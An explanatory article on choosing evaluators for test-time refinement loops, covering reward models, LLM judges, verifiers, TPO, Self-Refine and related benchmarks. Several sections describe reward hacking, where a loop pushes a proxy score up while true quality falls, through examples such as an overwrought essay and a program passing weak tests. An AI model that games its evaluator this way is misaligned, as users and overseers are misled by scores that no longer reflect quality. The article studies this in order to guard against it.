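# Choosing a reward model for iterative test-time refinement, and keeping the loop from exploiting it

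## What a refinement loop is and why its evaluator matters

Iterative test-time refinement is a way to get a better answer from a language model without training it further. The model writes a draft, an evaluator scores or criticises it, and the model writes a new version in response. This cycle repeats until some rule ends it. "Test time" means the period after training, when people use the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. The loop changes only the text given to the model and the choice among the drafts it has produced.

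In a *refinement loop*, a language model called the *generator* writes answers and repeatedly revises them with the help of an *evaluator*. The evaluator scores, ranks, criticises or accepts the answers. It can be a second model, the same model under different instructions, or an ordinary program. Each pass of evaluation and revision is a *round*.

Loops of this kind can improve results a lot, but they cost more to run. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, verified a loop that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on those puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to 31 dollars. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called the refinement loop the defining theme of that year's contest. But the puzzles suit the method unusually well, because each comes with worked examples, and a program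 can check whether a candidate solution reproduces them before anyone submits it. A cover letter or a meeting summary has no such examples, so the evaluator has to stand in for a reader's judgement, and a reward model is often used for this.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard training recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The recipe then assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise, an assumption that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability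 that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The loss, which training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose.

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.27. In both cases, training adjusts the weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the adjustment is larger in the second case.

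Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same result, because only the gap enters the formula. People compared answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't fix the level of the scores across prompts. A reward model can sensibly order five drafts of one letter, but a loop rule such as "stop when the score passes 2" is much less reliable, since a 2 may mean a fine answer to one prompt and a mediocre one to another.

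The training data also record only which answer won, not why. If the winners tended to be long and self-assured, the reward model will score such answers higher because those traits predict winning. A typical failure, according to Lambert, is a verbose, confident-sounding answer that scores well without being more helpful.

### Other kinds of evaluator

An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates or compares answers in words. It can be an off-the-shelf model with a prompt or a model trained specially for the task. With one widely copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, the judge gives a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt includes a warning against favouring the longer answer or the first one. Because either kind of judge writes text, it can explain its rating, and a builder can change the criteria by editing the prompt.

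A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer, and the step scores combine into a score for the whole. To train it, people label each step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. An *outcome reward model*, by contrast, learns only from whether the final answer was right, so it treats a solution that reaches the right answer despite faulty steps as a good one. Because labeling steps takes people a lot of time, a common shortcut is to count a step as correct if a language model, continuing from there, can still reach the right final answer within a fixed number of tries (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*).

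These distinctions are independent of each other. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) classifies trained evaluators by whether they produce a number or a written verdict, and separately by whether they judge the outcome or the steps, so a model that writes a comment on every step is an ordinary design.

The evaluator can also be a program that runs code against tests or compares an answer with a known one. Such a program isn't trained on human preferences, so it doesn't inherit their quirks, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. V and colleagues point out that a simple rule may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

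The terms *critic* and *verifier* describe what an evaluator does, however it is built. A *critic* writes comments that the generator uses to revise, while a *verifier* accepts or rejects an answer as correct. The literature uses both terms loosely, and V and colleagues call nearly every evaluator a verifier. The narrow sense is still worth keeping, because accepting an answer is different from preferring it to another.

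### Many drafts at once, or one draft many times

The simplest way to use an evaluator is *best-of-N*, which involves no revision. The generator writes N independent answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second.

In parallel sampling, a model writes several answers to the same prompt independently. In sequential sampling, as *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) defines it for machine translation, earlier attempts become part of the prompt for the next one. A refinement loop is sequential sampling with an evaluator. Mixtures are common. For example, a model might write four drafts, revise the best one, and then write four variants of the revision. A convenient measure for comparing the effort these schemes take is the *budget*, the number of answers the evaluator scores for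 one prompt. Sixteen independent samples use a budget of 16, and so do four drafts that are each revised three times.

Parallel sampling helps little when a generator rarely solves a problem, and this is the argument for working in sequence. Eight independent tries will include a correct answer about 94% of the time if the generator solves the problem three times in ten, but less than 1% of the time if it solves it once in a thousand. At that lower rate, it takes roughly 700 tries to have an even chance of a correct answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues on these grounds that parallel methods stop improving once the easy problems are solved, and that further gains must come from putting more work into each answer.

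*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel sampling with a majority vote did better than sequential sampling on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But the feedback in the sequential runs was a fixed sentence, such as a request to answer again or to look for problems in the previous response, so it did not depend on what was wrong with the draft. The result is evidence against revising without specific feedback, but it does not show how much a good evaluator would help.

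### The four jobs of an evaluator

An evaluator can do four jobs in a refinement loop. It can rank drafts so that the next round starts from the best one, supply or at least trigger the critique, decide when to stop, and pick the answer the user sees, which need not be the last one written.

A builder can split these roles among several evaluators or give them all to one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the generator as its own sole evaluator. In one arrangement, the model wrote three answers, then read them and chose one to submit. In another, it wrote one answer and criticised it. If the verdict was PASS, the process ended; otherwise, the model revised the answer.

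A reward model learns to order drafts, which is all that ranking requires, but it can't write a critique. Test-time preference optimization gets critiques by having a language model explain why the highest-scoring draft beat the lowest-scoring one.

Stopping needs a judgement that the answer is good enough, and mistakes here cut both ways, since a needless revision can spoil a correct answer. Yang and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of correct answers that revision breaks. The change in accuracy is then

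$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

If a refinement loop repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones, it raises a generator with 50% accuracy to 60% but lowers one with 80% accuracy to 78%, because the stronger generator has more correct answers to break. The loop therefore depends more on an evaluator that preserves correct answers as the generator gets stronger.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the final selection by taking the programs that five models had written for 100 programming problems and changing only the rule for choosing among them. When each model judged its own candidates, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Submitting the program that passed the most public example tests raised that to 453. Much of the gap arose because the judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases would have made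 61 more submissions correct. In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, judging with that fallback got 186 of 292 right, about the same as the 182 from a majority vote over the same candidates.

### When the score and the quality part ways

The *proxy score* is the number that the evaluator gives and the loop optimizes. *True quality* is what the user wants, which can be measured by correct answers, tests or independent human ratings. The two usually agree well enough to make the loop useful. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

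Suppose an LLM judge guides the revision of a student's essay about a grandmother's bakery. Its criteria are sensible and include vivid detail, but it scores ornate prose slightly too high. The first draft is plain, so the judge's feedback is to add sensory detail. The second draft describes the smell of the ovens and is better, so it gets a higher score and the same feedback. By the fourth draft, the flour "drifts like the ash of forgotten winters", and by the fifth, the grandmother has almost disappeared from the essay. The judge's scores for the five drafts might be 6, 7, 8, 8.5 and 9, while a panel of readers who see each draft without its history might give 6, 7, 7, 6 and 5.

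Neither model's weights changed. The optimization happened through the text. Each comment went into the generator's prompt, the generator wrote a new draft to satisfy it, and the draft went back to the same judge with the same weakness. Best-of-N can produce the same essay without any comments. The highest-scoring of fifty independent drafts will tend to be both good and overwrought, and it can be more overwrought when there are more drafts to choose from. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in essay refinement, with GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge.

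The panel in this example is a *held-out measure*, meaning one that has no influence on the loop. Without such a measure, the builder sees only the marks rise from 6 to 9.

Researchers define hacking differently. By the definition above, it starts with the third draft, where the judge's mark goes up and the readers' does not. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as hacking only when its true reward falls below what it was before optimisation. Here that happens at the fifth draft, the first one worse than the original. This stricter definition suits a claim that the loop did harm, but it identifies hacking too late to help someone decide when to stop, since the money spent on drafts after the second was wasted.

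### From training to test time

This worry predates language models. Economist Charles Goodhart's law, as popularly stated, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The standard examples in AI come from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's weights to earn more reward. In one, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

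*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. One example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have the two. The paper proves that, across all possible randomised behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards never varies. No learned reward model will meet that standard. However, the theorem concerns what a search could find, and the paper leaves open whether a hackable proxy is safe under limited search.

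That definition does not require the generator's weights to change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised against reward models using reinforcement learning, which changes the generator, and best-of-N, which only selects among its outputs. A larger reward model stood in for human raters, and under both methods its score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. This showed that selection alone is enough to cause the decline, at least when a model stands in for people. The essay experiment two years later extended the finding to revision and to human readers.

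Someone building a loop has five decisions to make, in a natural order. The first is which kind of evaluator the task calls for: a score, step scores, written criticism or a program. The second is which particular model to use, and public rankings such as those in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are a starting point. Those rankings rest on a fixed set of answers, whereas a loop keeps producing new ones, so the third decision is how to test the candidates inside the loop. The fourth is how much search to run against the chosen evaluator before reaching what *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold, the point beyond which more optimisation brings no more true reward. The last is how to protect the loop, whether by training better evaluators and combining them or, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes, by leaving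 the reward model alone and changing how the system samples from the generator.

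## How a score becomes a revised answer

A score of −2.6 doesn't show whether a draft is too short, too vague or wrong, so a loop built on a reward model needs a way to turn scores into instructions. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO; Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no extra training. The generator explains why its best-scoring draft beat its worst, then uses that explanation to write the next revision.

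### The algorithm

Let $x$ be the user's prompt, $M$ the generator and $R$ the reward model. TPO starts exactly as best-of-N does. The generator writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the loop stores answers and scores in a cache:

$$C = \{(v_i, R(v_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

A round begins by taking the highest-scoring answer $v$ and the lowest-scoring answer $\hat{v}$ from the cache. The loop puts both into a prompt, $P_{\text{loss}}$, under the labels "chosen" and "rejected", and the generator explains why one won and the other lost. Li and colleagues call this explanation the *textual loss*:

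$$\mathcal{L} = M(P_{\text{loss}}(x, v, \hat{v}))$$

A prompt called $P_{\text{grad}}$ then has the generator turn the explanation into advice for improving the chosen answer, the *textual gradient*:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = M(P_{\text{grad}}(\mathcal{L}))$$

Finally, the generator follows the advice and writes $N$ new answers:

$$\{v_{\text{new}}^{(j)}\}_{j=1}^{N} = M\left(P_{\text{update}}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}\right)\right)$$

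The reward model scores these too, and they join the cache. After $D$ rounds, the user gets the highest-scoring answer in the cache, whichever round it came from.

The names and notation come from an analogy with training, where the loss measures a model's error and the gradient gives the direction to move its weights. Here, the "loss" and "gradient" are both ordinary paragraphs of text, and the method uses no calculus.

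For most of their tests, Li and colleagues set $N=5$ and $D=2$, which gives 15 scored answers, five at the start and five in each of the two rounds. The generator runs 19 times because each round also needs one explanation and one piece of advice.

### One prompt worked through

In this invented example, someone asks why their basil is turning yellow, and the loop runs two rounds with three drafts each. The first draft is only "Water it less" and scores −4.1. The second lists three likely causes with a remedy for each and scores −1.2. The third lists the causes without remedies and scores −2.6.

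The loop gives the generator the second draft as the chosen answer and the first as the rejected one, and leaves out the third. The generator writes that the chosen answer covers several causes and what to do about each, while the rejected one covers a single cause. It then writes advice to add signs for telling the causes apart and to put the most common cause first. Three new drafts based on this advice score −0.4, −0.9 and −1.8.

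In the second round, the best answer in the cache is the new draft at −0.4, and the worst is still "Water it less". The generator compares a page of guidance with three words, again attributes the higher score to thoroughness, and recommends adding tips on prevention and fertiliser. The new drafts score 0.3, −0.5 and −0.7, and the user gets the one at 0.3.

The loop gained very little from the second comparison because the algorithm replaces the worst answer in the cache only when a revision scores below every earlier answer. Later rounds therefore tend to compare a polished draft with an early failure. The differences are easy to explain but give little information about what is still wrong with the polished draft.

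### The generator guesses the reasons

TPO uses the reward model's scores only to rank the drafts, so that it can pick out the highest and lowest and choose which one to return. The first round would have gone the same way if the first three drafts had scored 10, 12 and 11. The prompt leaves the scores out, so the generator has no information about how large the gap between two drafts' scores is.

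The generator can only guess why drafts scored as they did. The second basil draft may have scored well because it was a numbered list, and the generator wrongly credited the remedies. The next round of scoring partly checks the guess, since advice that lowers the scores doesn't produce a new best draft. But a wrong guess can still pass. Advice to add remedies also makes the answer longer, so if the reward model gives long answers high scores, the scores go up and the guess looks right.

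In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt was "How do you get water in the desert?" The rejected answer was one sentence about digging a hole or collecting morning dew. The chosen one described wells, rainwater collection, natural sources, desalination and fog nets. The generator produced a critique that described the short answer as oversimplified and the long one as comprehensive, and recommended adding real examples, limitations, practical tips and references. The revised answer has Bedouin wells, Saudi desalination plants and a closing paragraph recommending water-efficient appliances, but no references. It may well be the better answer for someone writing a school report, but the rejected sentence was arguably more useful for a stranded walker, and the loop had no way to determine which reader was asking.

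### What the method gained

The main test used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on example answers but not on preferences. The reward model was FsfairX, and a second reward model gave similar results. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are sets of open-ended requests on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems with known answers. The last row of the table shows Meta's own preference-trained version of the same model for comparison.

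| Model | Answers scored per prompt | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B without preference training | none | 44.1 | 61.8 | 16.8 | 27.8 |
| The same with TPO, $D=2$, $N=5$ | 15 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 40.5 | 33.0 |
| The same with TPO, $D=5$, $N=20$ | 120 | 77.5 | 71.8 | 55.7 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, no loop | none | 59.0 | 66.4 | 34.9 | 36.9 |

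The mathematics result is the most convincing because it counts correct answers, a held-out measure that writing style can't influence. The two AlpacaEval columns are less convincing because the judge tends to favour longer answers. With length control, which corrects for this, the gain from 15 scored answers shrinks from about 24 points to about 5, so much of the raw improvement probably came from longer answers. The Arena-Hard figures are not corrected for length. Li and colleagues also reported large gains on two further datasets, but they measured them with FsfairX itself, so those are gains in the proxy score.

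Increasing the budget eightfold added 7.8 points on Arena-Hard but only 0.6 on MATH-500. The reward-model scores also flattened early, rising most in the first round, so Li and colleagues settled on two rounds.

They also compared TPO with best-of-N, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 15 scored answers, TPO won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. Even counting the runs that produce its explanations and advice, TPO uses fewer generator runs than best-of-30 (19 against 30), though some of its prompts are longer. A conference poster by Li and colleagues splits the results by dataset, and the narrowest win was 53.5%, on Arena-Hard against best-of-60. The samples had at most 100 prompts per dataset, so chance alone could produce a lead that small. An LLM judge may also favor long answers, as the reward model does, which would inflate TPO's win rate.

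Li and colleagues tested whether comparing two drafts matters, or whether any request to revise would do, with a baseline they call *revision*. Like TPO, it takes the best draft from the cache, but the generator lists that draft's strengths and weaknesses without seeing a rejected one. On the model without preference training, revision also raised the reward-model scores, but TPO scored higher from the second round on. On models that already had preference training, revision added little while TPO still helped. So some of TPO's gain comes from rewriting the best draft and keeping the highest-scoring results, and the rest comes from the contrast with a bad draft. The baseline doesn't show that the generator's explanations are correct. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels at random would have tested that more directly.

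The method also needs a capable generator. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, the average score of the new drafts fell from round to round. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following. TPO limits the damage by returning the highest-scoring draft in the cache at the end, which may be one of the originals, but the money spent on the later drafts is still wasted.

### What it costs

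Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, where one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. They compare this with 72,840 PFLOPs for training the same 70B model on 64,000 preference examples by direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the weights to favour the better answer of each pair. One query therefore takes about 0.013% of the computation of that training run.

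But a builder pays for training once and for TPO on every query:

$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800$$

The saving disappears after roughly 7,800 queries, which a service handling a thousand queries a day would reach in about eight days. The true break-even point is slightly later, because a trained model also uses some computation to answer each query.

In Li and colleagues' tests, though, TPO beat the model trained this way on every benchmark. It also improved models that already had preference training, so a builder can use both. TPO on its own makes most sense where queries are few and valuable, or where preferences change too often for retraining. It also makes the user wait. Even if the loop writes each batch of drafts in parallel, two rounds require seven stages of generation, one after another: the first drafts, then an explanation, advice and new drafts in each round.

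### Self-Refine: the generator as its own critic

Revision from written feedback is older than TPO and doesn't require a reward model. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and revised it, with all earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt. The loop ran for up to four rounds and normally returned the last draft.

Refinement produced large gains on matters of taste. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first ones by 74.6% to 25.4%. In mathematics, ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed, rising from 74.8% to 75.0%, because its feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. Since about a quarter of its answers were wrong, it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

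Madaan and colleagues also varied the feedback itself. When the task was to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, the success score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with a generic request to improve, and zero with no feedback. For speeding up programs, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the value of a specific critique depends heavily on the task. They also examined 35 failures by hand and found that 61% came from feedback that proposed the wrong fix, 33% from feedback that put the error in the wrong place, and only 6% from a poor revision after good feedback. These were 2023 models and the proportions will have changed, but the finding is still relevant to TPO, where the generator also writes its own critique.

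### Accept or reject

Ranking mathematical proofs is of limited use because a proof is either sound or not. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop that uses the same language model, prompted differently, as generator and verifier. The verifier checks a proof step by step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification. The generator corrects the proof, and the verifier checks it again. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

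*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which later tested the published code, gives the remaining settings. A failed check sends the proof back for repair and restarts the count. The loop ends unsuccessfully after ten failures in a row or 30 iterations.

Huang and Yang solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three leading models of that year. An outside evaluation had scored the same models between 21% and 38% using best-of-32, where each model chose among its own proofs. The budgets weren't equal, because Huang and Yang ran the whole loop repeatedly until it produced a solution.

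Requiring five passes in a row makes false acceptances rare if the verifier's mistakes are independent. If it overlooks a certain flaw in one check out of five, the chance of overlooking it five times running is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the model misses that flaw every time, repeating the check doesn't help. The rule also rejects some good proofs. A correct proof that passes each check with probability 0.9 passes all five only 59% of the time, and is otherwise sent back for a repair it doesn't need. Huang and Yang report from experience that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they didn't measure its error rate, which is one reason others have trained verifiers specially.

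### Merging several drafts

TPO uses only two drafts per round, although a middling draft may contain the best paragraph. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, TSAN, designed to use several. It takes the drafts with the highest reward-model scores, four in the paper's tests. A language model writes a comparison of their merits, and a further prompt merges them into one new answer. The model then writes a critique of the merged answer and four new versions. The reward model scores everything, and the top drafts go into the next round. After the last round, the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The name refers to the attention mechanism inside language models, which combines pieces of information according to numerical weights. TSAN uses prose comparisons in place of those weights.

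After five rounds of each method, the results compared with TPO depend on the generator. Gpt-oss 20B is an open model from OpenAI, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B alone | with TPO | with TSAN | gpt-oss 20B alone | with TPO | with TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
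| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 3.0 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| XSTest | 75.2 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| MATH-500 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

On gpt-oss, merging beat TPO on every measure. On Llama the results were mixed, and TPO was clearly better at mathematics, where it is odd to splice together parts of several solutions. The Llama figures are also hard to interpret, because the model solved 22.0% of MATH-500 before any refinement in Mo and colleagues' tests, against 61.8% in Li and colleagues' tests. Mo and colleagues compressed the model's weights to four bits, but that doesn't usually do so much harm, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

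TSAN uses 11.78 PFLOPs per query, about 27% more than TPO. It raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the small model whose drafts got worse under TPO. Mo and colleagues suggest that concrete drafts are easier for a weak model to work from than an abstract critique. Their evidence is the score from the reward model that guided the loop, so it remains unclear whether the answers improved.

Merging can also go wrong in its own way, by leaking the loop's internal notes into the reply. In a case that Mo and colleagues print in full, a user wants a conversation about love and the universe. One of the new answers opens with a statement that it has integrated relationships found by "the attention mechanism", then lists its own emotional intelligence as a key feature.

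### Ranks and absolute scores

The designs differ in which of the evaluator's four jobs they use, and this determines what a builder needs from the evaluator.

| Design | Ranks drafts | Writes the critique | Stops the loop | Picks the answer | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | reward model | generator, from the best and worst drafts | fixed number of rounds | reward model | order only |
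| TSAN | reward model | generator, from the merged draft | fixed number of rounds | reward model | order only |
| Self-Refine | usually nothing | generator | round limit or a signal in the feedback | usually the last draft wins | content of the feedback, and the level of any stop score |
| Accept-or-reject | nothing | verifier | verifier | the accepted draft wins | whether the draft clears a fixed bar |

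TPO and TSAN need only the order of the drafts, which a reward model is trained to predict. Ending TPO as soon as a draft passes a set score would save money, but it would depend on the absolute level of the scores, which training doesn't fix. In Li and colleagues' example about universities for studying robotics, the first drafts scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The third draft ranks highest, but the scores don't show whether it is good enough. Ending the loop when a round produces no draft that outscores the previous best avoids this problem, because it needs only the order.

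If the loop needs a minimum acceptable score, the training data can provide one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" to the comparisons, so the data also record when an answer is unacceptable. The new score is the old one minus $C(x)$, the value of the outside option for prompt $x$. This doesn't change the order of the answers to any one prompt. The new score is the log-odds that a person would choose the answer over the outside option, so 0 means an even chance and 1 means about a 73% chance.

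Even a meaningful acceptance threshold becomes less reliable with more rounds of revision. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of bad drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 30 bad drafts is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. A generator that revises in response to the verifier's comments may find the verifier's weak spots faster.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses past runs, in which the builder knows which drafts were correct, to set the threshold for accepting a draft. For each new draft, the method compares the latest scores with those of incorrect drafts at the same round in the past runs. The result is an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the draft is incorrect. An incorrect draft therefore has at most a 1% chance of reaching an e-value of 100. A builder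 who will tolerate a 10% chance of returning a wrong answer over ten rounds can accept the first draft that reaches 100, because each round adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

That threshold is strict, but a further batch of labelled runs lets the method lower it while staying within the 10% limit. Labelling is the main expense. An e-value can't exceed the number of incorrect drafts logged for that round plus one, so an e-value of 100 requires at least 99 incorrect drafts. The guarantee holds no matter how the generator adapts to the verifier during a run, but only if new runs resemble the logged ones. The builder has to collect labels again if the generator changes, the critique prompt is rewritten, or users start asking for different things.

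## Which kind of evaluator to use: scalar scores, step scores or written critiques

The right kind of evaluator depends on how the loop uses its output and how often the loop runs it. TPO needs only a ranking of candidate responses, for example, while a loop that repairs proofs needs a list of errors.

For ranking drafts that no program can check, a scalar reward model uses the least compute. It processes each draft once and outputs only a number, with no reasons, so ten drafts take ten short runs.

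A process reward model shows roughly where a solution goes wrong. A loop can then keep the sound opening of a derivation and rewrite from the first bad line, or abandon a bad attempt before generating the rest of it. This only works if the answer divides into steps, which a condolence letter, for example, does not. Training data is also a problem. V and colleagues point out that the usual automatic labelling discards everything after the first failed step, which leaves few training examples of how a solution continues after an error.

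An LLM judge can give reasons, but ranking with one gets expensive. Rating each of $N$ drafts separately takes $N$ calls. Comparing them in pairs takes

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

calls, which is 45 for ten drafts, or 90 if the loop runs each pair in both orders to cancel a preference for whichever draft comes first. A judge that explains its verdicts also writes a paragraph every time.

A program that checks the answer is usually the best choice where one exists. A failed test shows the input and the wrong output, which is a usable critique. But the program can miss errors that its tests don't cover. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that asked for a fast routine for a standard matrix calculation. Both correctness tests reset the random seed to zero, so they tried only one matrix of each size, and the speed test didn't check its results.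 One submission got full marks even though its shortcut for two-by-two matrices fails when the entries differ enormously in magnitude. A loop that relied on these tests would have accepted it. Sun and colleagues' system, in which language-model agents write and run their own checks, found a failing matrix after trying 4,083.

### How JETTS tests a judge

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the JETTS benchmark to test whether LLM judges improve the answers a system returns. They tested ten judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The eight datasets cover mathematics, code and instruction following. AlpacaEval scores answers by a language model's preference, while the other seven use answer keys, tests or rules.

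In the *reranking* task, the judge picks the best of ten answers. One of these is the greedy answer, which the generator produces by always taking the most probable next token, and the other nine are random samples. Zhou and colleagues define *normalized helpfulness* as

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the performance of the judge's picks, $p_{\text{greedy}}$ that of the greedy answers, and $p_{\text{oracle}}$ that of a perfect selector. Suppose the greedy answer is correct for 60% of problems and at least one of the ten is correct for 80%. A judge whose picks are correct 65% of the time has $h = 5/20 = 0.25$. If its picks are correct only 58% of the time, $h$ is −0.10, and the builder would do better to skip the judge and return the greedy answer.

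*Beam search* applies the judge to unfinished answers in mathematics and code. The generator writes ten candidate first lines, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each in two ways, making ten candidates again. The search goes up to ten lines deep, so a judge that compares pairs may need 450 comparisons per prompt before the final ranking. The measure is again $h$.

In the *refinement* task, the judge rates and criticises the greedy answer, the generator revises it, and this repeats up to nine times. The judge then picks among the versions. Refinement has no natural upper limit to normalise against, so Zhou and colleagues use the *effective improvement ratio*:

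$$\delta = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{reranked}}},\ \frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{greedy}}}\right)$$

Suppose greedy answers are correct 60% of the time, reranked ones 65% and refined ones 63%. The ratio of refined to reranked accuracy is 0.97, the ratio of refined to greedy accuracy is 1.05, and $\delta$ is 0.97. Refinement improved on the greedy answers, but using the same judge to choose among ten independent answers would have improved accuracy more.

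| Evaluator | Reranking, $h$ | Beam search, $h$ | Refinement, $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 | – |
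| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |
| 7B process reward model | – | 0.195 | – |

### Ranking and step search

In reranking, the best judge scored 0.177 and the best reward model 0.113. The two judges that came out ahead have 70 billion parameters each and compared every pair of answers, while the reward models have 8 to 27 billion and scored each answer once. No smaller judge scored above 0.04, so the reward model is the better ranker for a builder without the compute to run a 70B model 45 times per prompt. Even the best judge captured less than a fifth of the improvement that a perfect selector would have found.

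The effect of judges varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Judges helped most with instruction following, helped somewhat with mathematics, and mostly made results worse on code. On two mathematics datasets where a program can extract the final answer, no judge reliably beat a majority vote, which needs no evaluator. Within instruction following, judges helped on AlpacaEval, which a language model scores, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeyed the instructions. This contrast is a reason for caution when measuring a loop with an LLM judge, because some of the apparent improvement may come from one language model agreeing with another about style.

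In beam search, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model beat every judge, scoring 0.195 against 0.138 for the best judge. It was trained only on mathematics but also did reasonably well on code. The judges had learned to assess complete answers, and a note in the prompt that the answer might be unfinished didn't make up for that.

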